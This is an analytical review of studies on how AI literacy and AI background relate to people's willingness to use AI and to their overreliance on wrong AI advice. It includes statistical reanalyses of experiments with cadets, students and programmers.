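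Analyzing the countries separately would not settle the question. Each country contributed about a ninth of the data, so the standard errors would be about three times as large. The coefficient of the squared term is 2.4 standard errors from zero in the pooled sample, but it would be about 0.8 in a single country with the same curve, too few to distinguish the curve from a straight line.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the survey in 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot (ChatGPT came out that November). The list of products in the experience score includes "a chatbot that offers advice or customer support" but no general-purpose assistant. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day but doesn't program or follow AI news could therefore have a low score.

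Kahn and colleagues argue that a new public sample should give the same results because the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. That premise is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center's finding that 49% of US adults used chatbots by February 2026. Even so, raising the average AI background score from 0.23 to the turning point of 0.42 would by itself add only about one predicted switch per hundred trials. But today's chatbot users might respond to AI advice differently from people with the same score in 2022, and the model can't predict that difference.

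### Switching and overreliance

Horowitz and Kahn interpret frequent switching as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. But their switch rate combines trials with right and wrong advice, and it can also count people who changed an answer that already matched the advice.

The peak of the curve could therefore come from overreliance, useful corrections or both. For the same reason, reweighting these switch rates to match another population would not estimate that population's overreliance.

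For participants who got fewer than three practice rounds right, the preprint partly separates reliance on right and wrong advice. The share of their switches to the AI's answer that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that AI background may help people choose when to follow the AI's advice. But the analysis leaves out trials on which people kept their own answer, so it doesn't show how often they followed wrong advice when it was given. The share also depends on how often people were wrong at first, since those who make more mistakes have more to correct.

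### Following wrong advice among cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues reported the results for wrong advice separately. They compared 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets took part in May 2025. For this comparison, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the visible clues.

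The young adults followed wrong advice on 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) and the cadets on 20 of 516 (3.9%). These percentages understate overreliance because the denominators include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' model predicted that the young adults would follow it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

Even those rates include trials on which the person's first answer was already wrong and the advice matched it. Schemmer and colleagues' stricter definition excludes these trials. The young adults got 52% of their practice rounds right and the cadets 77%. If they were as accurate in the scored rounds as in practice, and half the advice was wrong, overreliance under the stricter definition would be about 35% among the young adults and 10% among the cadets. The scored rounds had a time limit, so their first answers were probably less accurate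 and the strict rates higher.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a related problem. The researchers counted 718 such trials among the young adults and 229 among the cadets, about 45% of all trials in both groups, and concluded that cadets were no less averse to algorithms. But if half the advice was right, the young adults would have rejected about 90% of the right advice. They would have had to disagree with it at least that often, which is implausible for people who got half their practice rounds right. The count therefore probably includes many trials on which a person kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, so it can't show that the two groups underrelied equally.

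AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116), and the coefficient for attitudes to AI was almost identical. This is the closest available test of whether AI background affects overreliance, but the model had no squared term, so it didn't test the curve and could have missed a pattern in which people with a moderate background overrelied the most. The model also used only 870 trials, compared with 26,214 for the original curve.

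The cadets' average AI background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the young adults. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that the cadets were further along the curve toward well-judged reliance. But in the original model, switching peaks at a score of 0.42, so the model predicts that people with the cadets' average score switch at close to the highest rate. The cadets actually switched on only 14% of trials with advice, compared with 23% for the young adults.

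The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the cadet study weighted all three components equally and added technical degrees to the experience score. Applying the original weights to the cadets' average component scores gives about 0.39, still close to the peak. The cadets still overrelied less after the researchers controlled for AI background, attitudes, practice score, age and sex. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI as possible reasons. The groups also differed in country and year, as the cadets were at an American academy in 2025 and the young adults in the comparison group came from nine countries in 2022.

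## AI literacy and stated willingness to use AI

Horowitz and Kahn's index of AI background combines what people know about AI with how much they have used it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel tested knowledge on its own and found that people with lower AI literacy are typically more willing to use AI. Of the 301 Prolific members they asked, 64% predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

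### The literacy tests

Tully and colleagues wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test with advice from data scientists and programmers. The questions cover, for example, what training data is for and whether algorithms can be biased. Some have little to do with AI, such as one about a data standard for payment cards. The researchers had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT write questions for a second, 17-question test on 17 AI skills that earlier researchers had listed. On both tests, the score is the number of correct answers.

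Some of the official answers are debatable. The 17-question test counts "they are programmed by computer code" as right and "they are programmed using data" as wrong, although a specialist could defend either answer for a system that learns from examples.

Downes (2025), in *AI Is for the Ignorant*, objects that Tully and colleagues arguably define AI literacy as skepticism, in which case they have only shown that skeptical people are skeptical. At least one test question supports this objection. The correct answer to what AI typically excels at is "pattern recognition", and "creativity" is marked wrong. Someone who thinks AI is creative loses a point, and is probably also happier to let AI write a funny story, one of the study's tasks. But Tully and colleagues also analyzed the technical questions separately from those about limitations and ethics. On both tests, people who did worse on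 the technical questions were still more receptive to AI, so skepticism doesn't explain the whole result.

### The link across countries and individuals

The researchers first compared 27 countries. They measured each country's AI literacy with a Tortoise Media index that scores AI "talent" using job titles, programming activity and coursework. For receptivity, they used a late-2021 Ipsos survey that asked online adults whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. Average agreement was about 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of the talent score, or about 3.6 points lower after the researchers controlled for life expectancy, education and income with the Human Development Index.

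This comparison provides little evidence about individuals, because the talent score mostly measures specialists, while the survey covers ordinary internet users. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI.

The other six studies tested individuals. The last column of the table gives the share of variation in receptivity that literacy accounts for, calculated from the published t statistics as t² / (t² + degrees of freedom).

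| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 401 Mechanical Turk members | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 members of Lucid, with US quotas | Prefers AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
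| 5 | 1,000 Prolific members | Agrees with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 Mechanical Turk members | Prefers AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 members of Toluna | Prefers AI to a human for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks | – |

The link is consistent but modest. In Study 4, where it was strongest, someone with five more correct answers scored half a point lower on a seven-point scale. It almost disappeared in the Prolific study, but that study also used a different measure of receptivity, so the panel may not explain the difference.

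AI literacy scores also differ between panels. On the 17-question test, Prolific members averaged 12.6 and Mechanical Turk members 12.5, compared with 10.0 for Toluna members. On the 25-question test, Mechanical Turk members averaged 18.5 and Lucid members 13.2. Both gaps are about one standard deviation or more. Some of the difference may be because Lucid and Toluna members answered less carefully.

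Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific members had far more experience with AI than a census-matched sample. Prolific members can know more about AI and use it more than other people, even if the most knowledgeable among them are slightly less keen on it. The relationship between knowledge and willingness within one panel is therefore a poor guide to how that panel differs from the public, and a negative one doesn't imply that Prolific and Mechanical Turk understate how willing the public is to use AI.

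### Studies with the opposite result

*A double-edged impact of AI literacy* reports that consumers with higher AI literacy were more willing to use AI products, and describes this as the usual finding. The disagreement between studies may come partly from how they measure literacy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 based on self-ratings and three on performance.

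Self-ratings of AI literacy can mix knowledge with use. The literacy questionnaire in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on reliance, asks people how skillfully they use AI at work and how often they use products such as ChatGPT. People who like AI will score higher on such questions even if they know nothing about how it works. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) analyzed the components of AI literacy separately and found that people who used generative AI often were more accepting of AI applications, while those who reported understanding AI ethics were less accepting. A single literacy score would have combined these opposite relationships.

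### Why AI can seem magical

Tully and colleagues compare AI to a magic trick, which is less impressive once you know how it works. People who know little about AI may think it needs feelings to write a love poem. They find it magical that AI can write one, feel awe and want to use AI. People who know more understand that AI can produce the poem from patterns in its training data, without feeling anything.

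Study 4 tested this by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the link between literacy and receptivity is explained by seeing AI as magical. It multiplied the relationship between literacy and this view by the relationship between this view and receptivity. The result was between −0.01 and −0.03 per correct answer (95% confidence interval), out of a total of −0.10, so seeing AI as magical accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the link.

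Study 5 tested a longer chain, in which low literacy makes AI seem magical, which inspires awe, which increases receptivity. The association between literacy and receptivity through this path was between −0.02 and −0.05, about as large as the overall association of −0.04. The path can be that large because literacy is also related to receptivity in the opposite direction, since people who knew more about AI considered it more capable, which would make them more willing to use it.

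Mediation analysis can't establish whether people saw AI as magical before they liked it. People who already like AI may be more inclined to call it magical, and one of the awe statements, "I feel that I am witness to something grand", is close to a statement of enthusiasm.

A supplementary experiment with 1,032 Lucid members came closer to a direct test. Half read a description of AI-generated music as magical, and the other half read a description of it as practical and efficient. All participants then said how likely they were to have AI write a birthday song for a friend. If the theory is right, literacy should be more strongly related to willingness after the magical description. The correlation was −0.12 with the magical description and −0.06 with the practical one, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .382), so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the explanation.

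### Capability, ethics and fear

People with low AI literacy might be more receptive simply because they think better of AI. For this to explain the link, they would have to rate it as more capable, more ethical or less frightening than other people do. Tully and colleagues found no sign of this:

- **Capability:** In Study 5, ratings of AI's capability rose by 0.07 points on a seven-point scale with each extra correct answer. Among another 203 people, who rated AI on the 26 tasks from Study 6, there was no clear relationship (0.01 points, p = .531).
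- **Ethics:** Among 202 people who rated the same tasks, those who knew more thought it more ethical to give them to AI (0.036 points per correct answer).
- **Fear:** In Study 5, people who knew less were more afraid of AI's effect on humanity.

Controlling for perceived capability and fear strengthened the link in Study 5 between low literacy and willingness to use AI. People with low literacy were thus more willing to use AI even though they considered it less capable. Their willingness may not lead to overreliance, because people who doubt AI's ability may check its answers more carefully.

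### Tasks where the link weakens or reverses

If AI seems magical only when it does something human, literacy should matter less for tasks that need only calculation. In Study 6, separate groups rated the 26 tasks. The link between literacy and willingness to use AI was weaker for tasks that these groups considered objective, and for those they thought required fewer distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humor.

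Study 7 tested this with ten pairs of tasks, each matching a more human task with another from the same field. In news reporting, for example, the tasks were writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts, and in health care they were counseling dying patients and analyzing test results. Each participant rated either the ten more human tasks or the ten others. With each correct answer, receptivity fell by 0.12 points for the more human tasks and rose by 0.08 points for the others.

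Most tasks in reliance experiments resemble the second kind. Participants count crowds, recognize aircraft or judge the prices of used cars, which doesn't seem to require feelings or a sense of humor. For such tasks, Study 7 suggests that people with higher AI literacy are more willing to use AI. That fits the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where switching increased with AI background, although they measured behavior and used a different index.

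### A reanalysis by type of tool

Of the seven studies, only Study 3 asked participants about their past use of real AI products. They reported how often they had used five kinds of tool in the previous six months, from "never" to weekly, and Tully and colleagues averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed their public data and reproduced the negative link between literacy and overall use. He then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps).

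His main model is an ordered logistic regression, which uses the order of the answers without assuming equal steps between them. It controls for age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy. The table gives the change in the log-odds of more frequent use for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy. The last row uses the original paper's control variables.

| Control variables | Writing assistants | Other four kinds of tool |
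|---|---|---|
| Main model | −0.090 (p = .387) | −0.377 (p < .001) |
| Original paper's controls | −0.290 (p = .010) | −0.502 (p < .001) |

In the main model, literacy did not significantly predict use of writing assistants. For the other tools, it mostly predicted whether people had used them at all. The predicted probability of never having used one of these other tools rose from 50% at two standard deviations below average literacy to 82% at two above. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27% to 35%.

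The result for writing assistants depends on the control variables. The original paper's controls include technology readiness, a measure of how inclined people are to adopt new technology. People with higher AI literacy scored higher on this measure, and people who scored higher used AI more. Among people with equal technology readiness, those with less AI literacy used writing assistants more. Inouzhe Valdes therefore does not conclude that literacy is unrelated to the use of writing assistants. The difference between writing assistants and the other tools is also less certain with these controls. The two coefficients differ by 0.21, or about 1.6 standard errors if the estimates were independent.

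Careless answering could produce a similar pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the literacy test and, because "never" is only one of five options, will have an 80% chance of reporting that they use any given tool. About two thirds of participants reported using writing assistants, so random answers would barely change that figure. For each of the other tools, however, 65–78% of participants had never used it, so random answers would make low scorers look like much heavier users. The original researchers used an attention check, and literacy still predicted use after they controlled for general knowledge, on which careless participants would also do badly. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link between low literacy and use, but it may have enlarged it.

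Tully and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The reanalysis weakens the case that people with low AI literacy make more use of chatbots, now the most familiar form of AI. It does not affect the team's other studies, which used different measures.

### Statistical literacy and trust in 20 countries

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, studied a related kind of knowledge, statistical literacy. They recruited people in 20 countries through social media and analyzed the 1,921 who gave complete answers, whose average age was 26. Participants answered 14 questions on statistics and read 12 scenarios about algorithms. Six scenarios had low stakes, such as recommending restaurants or sorting email, and six had high stakes, such as selecting job applicants, supporting court decisions or controlling a car's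 brakes. After each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the algorithm regularly and to recommend it.

People with higher statistical literacy trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high and more when they were low. Half of the scenarios included a sentence naming the algorithm's method and praising its accuracy. For these, the statistical model's coefficients imply that people who answered all 14 literacy questions correctly would rate their trust 0.60 points lower at high stakes and 0.62 points higher at low stakes than people who answered none correctly. Without that sentence, their trust would be 0.58 points lower at high stakes and 0.25 points higher at low stakes. Real differences would be smaller, since few people score 0 or 14.

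The abstract says that the positive relationship at low stakes applies to people who are highly familiar with algorithms. The published model doesn't test this, because it includes familiarity only as a separate predictor, so the estimated effect of familiarity is the same at every level of stakes and statistical literacy. That effect is large: trust rises by 0.55 points for each point on a five-point familiarity scale. But participants rated their own familiarity, so people who feel comfortable with algorithms may have scored high on both familiarity and trust.

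The results partly agree with the magic explanation. Several of the high-stakes scenarios involve judging people, which seems to require human qualities, and participants who knew more about AI were warier of using it in them. Braking a car is also high-stakes but doesn't require a sense of humor or feelings. The scenarios vary in both their stakes and how human the task seems, so the study can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them with scenarios such as an AI writing a joke for a friend (human, low stakes) and an AI calculating a drug dose (not human, high stakes).

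### Why willingness to use AI is not overreliance

None of these studies shows whether people follow wrong advice. Participants in the 20-country study rated imaginary algorithms, and Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues call for observing users directly. In most of their studies, Tully and colleagues asked participants about their preferences. In Study 3, they recorded how often people used AI but not what they did with its answers.

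Study 2 shows how willingness and overreliance can come apart. For each of four writing assignments, students chose one of five options:

1. Not use AI
2. Use it for ideas
3. Use it for a first draft, then rewrite it
4. Have it complete the assignment, then check the facts and fix any errors
5. Have it complete the assignment and submit the text as written

The researchers averaged each student's four answers, so students who would use AI very differently can count as equally receptive. A student who would check the AI's output on all four assignments (option 4) scores 4, and so does one who would submit its output unchanged on three assignments (option 5) and do the fourth without AI. The data are public, so researchers could calculate how often students with different levels of literacy chose option 5, but that would still measure only what students say they would do.

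The number of wrong answers a person acts on depends on three things:

wrong answers followed = times AI is used × share of its answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers the person follows

Suppose 10% of an AI's answers are wrong. Someone who uses it 100 times and follows 20% of the wrong answers acts on two of them. Someone who uses it 20 times and follows 80% of the wrong ones acts on an average of 1.6. The frequent user overrelies at a quarter of the other's rate but acts on slightly more wrong answers.

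Willingness to use AI therefore matters when researchers apply an overreliance estimate from an experiment to actual AI users. In most reliance experiments, everyone sees the same amount of advice, but outside the laboratory, people who are more willing to use AI see more of it. Suppose that half the public has low AI literacy, uses AI three times a week and follows 50% of wrong advice, while the other half uses it once a week and follows 30%. The average person follows 40% of wrong advice. But if the AI errs equally often for both groups, the first group receives three quarters of the wrong advice, so people follow 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 45% of all the wrong advice given.

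To connect willingness with overreliance, researchers would have to measure both in the same people. They would test participants' AI literacy and let them choose on each trial whether to consult the AI, as a behavioral measure of willingness. They would record a first answer before showing any advice, count separately how often participants follow right and wrong advice, and log whether participants check the advice. The trials would need to include both human-seeming and calculation tasks, because Study 7 suggests that the relationship between literacy and willingness runs in opposite directions for the two types of task.

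## AI literacy and the acceptance of wrong AI suggestions

*Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) reports an experiment in which 432 undergraduates in computing courses at the University of Florida received advice from an AI assistant, some of it deliberately wrong. Students' self-rated AI literacy had almost no overall relationship with how well they relied on the assistant. Higher self-rated literacy was related to better decisions only among students who ended up trusting the assistant less.

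### Python problems with a misleading assistant

Each student read 14 short blocks of Python code and tried to work out what each one would print. A chatbot suggested an answer to every problem and explained its reasoning. The researchers set these suggestions in advance so that eight were right and six contained a logical or syntax error. Students could then ask follow-up questions, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered.

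Appropriate reliance was the share of the 14 problems on which a student accepted a right suggestion or rejected a wrong one. It averaged 61.8%. Students followed 86.0% of the wrong suggestions and rejected 2.4% of the right ones. A student who followed every suggestion would score 57.1% (8 out of 14), so the average student did better by less than one problem.

Students saw the suggestion together with the problem, without first answering it themselves. The 86.0% figure is therefore based on the loose definition of overreliance, which includes students who would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

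After the last problem, students rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.01. Appropriate reliance fell by 3.65 percentage points for each extra point of trust. A curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, explaining 18.5% of the variation instead of 17.3%. If trust is measured from its average, the published coefficients give

appropriate reliance = 60.9 − 3.18 × t + 0.56 × t²

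where t is the trust rating minus 5.01. (The 60.9 is calculated from the sample's averages.) The last column of the table assumes that students accepted every right suggestion.

| Trust rating | Predicted appropriate reliance | Wrong suggestions rejected, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 64.7% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 61.0% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 58.3% | 0.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | 0 |

The least trusting students had the highest scores. Moderate trust might have worked better if low trust had led students to reject good suggestions, but they almost never did. The curve probably flattens at high trust ratings because scores have little room left to fall. At a rating of 7, the predicted score is about what a student would get by following every suggestion.

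The researchers measured trust after the task, so the relationship could run in either direction. Students who noticed errors had reason to give the assistant a lower rating. An earlier pilot by the same group supports this reading. Trust in the chatbot after the task correlated with overreliance at .441, whereas general trust in AI, measured beforehand, did not correlate significantly with it.

### AI literacy and need for cognition as moderators

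Pitts and colleagues then tested whether the link between trust and appropriate reliance depended on the student. They had asked students before the task to rate their AI literacy and their need for cognition, which is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. With trust (T) and AI literacy (L) both measured in standard deviations from the average, the model is

appropriate reliance = 61.9 − 4.62 × T + 0.92 × L − 1.03 × T × L

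The last term, the interaction between trust and AI literacy (p = .014), means that scores decline more steeply with trust among students with higher AI literacy. For each additional standard deviation of trust, the predicted score falls by 3.6 points for students one standard deviation below average in literacy and by 5.7 points for those one standard deviation above. The table gives the predicted scores, again with the constant calculated from the sample's averages.

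| Trust in the assistant | Low AI literacy (−1 SD) | High AI literacy (+1 SD) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−1 SD) | 64.6% | 68.5% | 3.9 points |
| Average | 61.0% | 62.8% | 1.8 points |
| High (+1 SD) | 57.4% | 57.2% | −0.2 points |

Among students with low trust, those with high AI literacy did better by about half a problem out of 14, but literacy made no difference among students with high trust.

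Need for cognition followed the same pattern, with an interaction of −0.99 (p = .040). Students who enjoyed effortful thinking scored about 3 points higher than those who didn't when trust was low, and about 1 point lower when trust was high.

Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective or AI-literate students may stop checking suggestions once they trust the system. But the two scores in the bottom row are almost exactly 57.1%, the score a student gets by following every suggestion. If highly trusting students accept nearly every suggestion, their scores will be similar regardless of their literacy or the reason for their trust. A difference could appear in a task with errors that more students catch.

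The evidence for moderation is also fairly weak. The researchers tested four characteristics, and two had interactions that were significant at the .05 level. Neither would remain significant under a common correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold to .0125. The interactions for the other two, confidence in one's programming and self-rated programming knowledge, were smaller and not significant.

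AI literacy on its own correlated with appropriate reliance at only .03. This may be because two opposing associations in the model nearly cancel out. At average trust, a student with one standard deviation more literacy scored 0.92 points higher. But more literate students also trusted the assistant more, by 0.15 standard deviations, and that additional trust was associated with a score about 0.69 points lower.

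### Correlations that disappeared in the larger sample

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) reports the pilot. Fifty students at the same university worked through 14 Python problems with the same mix of right and wrong suggestions. The table compares the correlations with appropriate reliance in the two studies.

| Characteristic | 50 students (2025) | 432 students (2026) |
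|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Not significant | .03 |
| Need for cognition | .371 | .04 |
| Confidence in own programming | .333 | .02 |
| Self-rated programming knowledge | .370 | −.04 |
| Trust in the chatbot after the task | −.303 | −.42 |

Only the correlation with trust held up. With 50 participants, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be statistically significant, so a small study that reports only significant correlations tends to overestimate their size.

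Pitts and colleagues don't state whether the 432 students include the original 50. If they do, the correlation with need for cognition among the other 382 would be roughly zero instead of .04, so the overlap would matter little.

The pilot also found that students with less programming knowledge rejected more correct suggestions (a correlation of −.439). None of the characteristics measured before the task, including AI literacy, significantly predicted how often students followed wrong suggestions. Pitts and colleagues suggest that students may feel knowledgeable about AI without being able to spot unreliable answers.

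### One bad suggestion from a coding assistant

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) studied what programmers do when they receive bad advice, and what they do on the next task, after finding out how the advice performed. The students in Florida, by contrast, never learned which suggestions were wrong. The programmer study was a registered report. The journal Business & Information Systems Engineering reviews the plans for such studies before the researchers collect any data (BISE, *Registered Reports*), which makes it harder to adjust predictions to fit the results.

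*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* describes a plan to recruit at least 550 US programmers on Prolific and measure their AI literacy with a questionnaire. The programmers would write Python code for three tasks. After each first attempt, they would see code suggested by the assistant GitHub Copilot, revise their own if they wished, and learn how many tests each version had passed. One group would receive good suggestions on all three tasks. The other would receive a bad suggestion on the second task and good ones on the other two.

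Copilot gave bad advice because it had no access to the data file and guessed the column names. In one example, the task was to remove incomplete rows from a table of job listings. The bad code was nearly the same as the good code but also named columns for location, industry and sector.

The predictions drew on correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behavior by someone's character and overlook the circumstances. Someone who knows little about AI might conclude from the invented columns that Copilot is a poor programmer, and then ignore its next suggestion too. Someone who knows that it couldn't see the file might reject the bad code but take the next suggestion seriously. The researchers made five predictions:

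- People take less of the advice when it is bad.
- People who have received bad advice take less of the good advice that follows.
- People with higher AI literacy take less advice overall.
- AI literacy reduces advice-taking most when the advice is bad.
- After bad advice, people with higher AI literacy take more of the next good advice than people with lower literacy.

Leffrang and colleagues report that AI-literate programmers took less advice, especially when it was bad, "but not exclusively". This matches the third and fourth predictions. The fifth prediction was prominent in the summary of the plan, but the summary of the findings omits it and describes the mistrust as both beneficial and detrimental. AI-literate programmers thus seem to have avoided some bad advice but also missed some good advice.

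Effect sizes are available only secondhand. OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a consultancy's summary of the published article, reports that among 542 programmers, advice-taking was 3.5% lower for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy. It also reports that advice-taking fell by 5.6% on the task with the bad advice and by 9.4% on the next one. If those figures are right, programmers cut back more on the good advice that came after the bad suggestion than on the bad suggestion itself. That would make sense, because they learned the test results only after they had finished revising.

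Weight of advice, the study's measure of advice-taking, normally applies to numbers. The researchers adapted it to code by dividing the distance between a programmer's first and final versions by the distance between the first version and the advice. They averaged three distances, based on characters, words and meaning. A programmer who copied Copilot's code but deleted the invented columns would score high despite avoiding the advice's error. Someone who ignored the advice and rewrote their own code would also score high. A lower score on bad advice is therefore only indirect evidence of less overreliance.

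The researchers controlled who received bad advice but not who was AI-literate. Their finding about literacy therefore comes from comparing people who already differed in literacy, as in the Florida studies. To measure the effect of literacy itself, researchers have to teach it to some participants and not to others.

### A short lesson for Estonian students

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested an AI literacy lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. About half, chosen at random, read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The control group read only a general introduction. On average, the lesson group read for 4.3 minutes and the control group for 0.9.

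All the students then saw eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's actual answers, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each answer. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| | Lesson (19 students) | Control (17 students) | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7.2 points (−27 to +13) |
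| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% | +17.7 points (+2 to +33) |

The lesson did not significantly reduce overreliance, but it increased underreliance. The control group accepted right answers 25 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14 points for the lesson group. Judging by these averages, the lesson made students more reluctant to use ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

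The study is too small to show that such a lesson has no effect on overreliance. The interval runs from a reduction of 27 points, which would cut the control group's rate roughly in half, to an increase of 13 points. With these group sizes, the lesson would have needed to lower overreliance by about 28 points to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result on a standard two-sided test. Detecting a reduction of 10 points would take around 130 students in each group. Puppart and Aru call for larger experiments but expect any effect to be modest, although their data can't rule out a large one.

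They also doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because that should have lowered overreliance too. But general aversion remains a possible explanation, because overreliance was 7 points lower in the lesson group, and the confidence interval easily includes a fall of 17.7 points, which would match the rise in underreliance.

The study's design makes the increase in underreliance harder to interpret. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer could choose only from four other options. Someone who wanted to solve the puzzle before trusting ChatGPT therefore counted as rejecting its advice and, when ChatGPT was right, could not choose the correct answer even after working it out. A lesson that encourages checking could raise this measure of underreliance without making anyone distrust correct answers.

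The researchers also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson text. This removed the most hurried readers from the lesson group but not the control group. Students who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones, so the exclusion may have contributed to both differences.

It is also unclear what the lesson taught. Students in the lesson group felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about these. A knowledge test before and after the lesson would have shown whether they learned anything.

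### Other attempts to teach caution

Short lessons sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may respond differently to ChatGPT because they already know it.

Telling people to be skeptical of AI may not help either. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research center TRR 318, describes two image classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. The AI's advice got worse as the experiments went on. Participants who had been encouraged to distrust it did no better than the others, and tended to do worse. Like the Estonian results, this suggests that caution alone doesn't help people recognize which advice is wrong.

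A longer course may do more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 middle school students attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop covered how language models work, why they make mistakes and how to ask better questions. Students who attended asked follow-up questions more often (59% versus 28%) and judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct.

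The last result is the most relevant to overreliance because it concerns whether students could tell right answers from wrong ones. The workshop also taught students to act on their doubts by adding context and asking again, whereas the Estonian students saw a screenshot and could only accept or reject it. Unless the researchers assigned students to the workshop at random, those who took it may already have differed from those who did not.

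### AI literacy and judging one's own performance

People who misjudge their results may see no need to check the AI's answers. In the ChatGPT study described by Neuroscience News, AI-literate people overestimated their performance more than novices did, and the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared. The researchers attribute this to cognitive offloading, in which people hand the thinking over to the system and accept its output without reflecting on it.

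A link between AI literacy and overestimating one's own performance means different things depending on whether people took a literacy test or rated themselves. Two people might know equally little about AI and each solve 12 of 20 problems with ChatGPT's help. The more self-assured one might rate their AI literacy as high and guess that they solved 17, while the more modest one rates it as low and guesses 13. Literacy would then seem to go with overestimation, although the two people differ only in confidence. The same link on a test would be better evidence that knowledge of AI makes people overconfident, because self-assurance doesn't improve a test score.

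The student experiments also suggest that people have a limited sense of how well they are doing. In the Florida pilot, students' ratings of their own overreliance correlated with their actual overreliance at .355, which explains about 13% of the variation. In Estonia, students rated their confidence in their answers at about 3.6 out of 5 but answered only 43% of the puzzles correctly. The lesson group's confidence was not statistically significantly lower than the control group's.

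### Why measured and taught literacy can give different results

People who know a lot about AI usually differ from others in more than their knowledge. They may have more education, be better at the task or be more interested in technology. A comparison between more and less literate people includes the effects of all these differences:

observed difference = effect of AI literacy + effect of the traits that come with it

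A lesson changes what participants know but not their schooling, ability or interests. If a random half of participants receive it, the two groups are the same in these respects on average, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the lesson.

Suppose that AI literacy has no effect on whether people accept wrong suggestions, but that skilled programmers accept 40% of them and unskilled programmers 80%. If 70% of AI-literate people are skilled programmers, they accept 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52% of wrong suggestions. If only 30% of other people are skilled, they accept 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%. AI-literate people therefore accept wrong suggestions 16 percentage points less often, but teaching AI literacy would not reduce acceptance, though a programming course might.

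Enthusiasm for AI can also hide a real benefit of literacy. Enthusiastic people tend to learn about AI and may also trust it more. Their knowledge could make them better at spotting errors while their enthusiasm makes them less likely to look, leaving no correlation between literacy and overreliance. The Florida results could fit this pattern, since AI-literate students trusted the assistant more. If so, a lesson that added knowledge without adding enthusiasm would reduce overreliance, even though the correlation was close to zero.

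A lesson can also affect people differently from the AI literacy it is meant to produce. Someone who has used AI for years may have learned from their own mistakes which kinds of answers to check, whereas a four-minute text gives readers a general warning that may affect all their decisions for the next half hour. Checking an answer also takes knowledge of the subject, which AI lessons don't teach; the Estonian text, for example, contained nothing about solving math puzzles.

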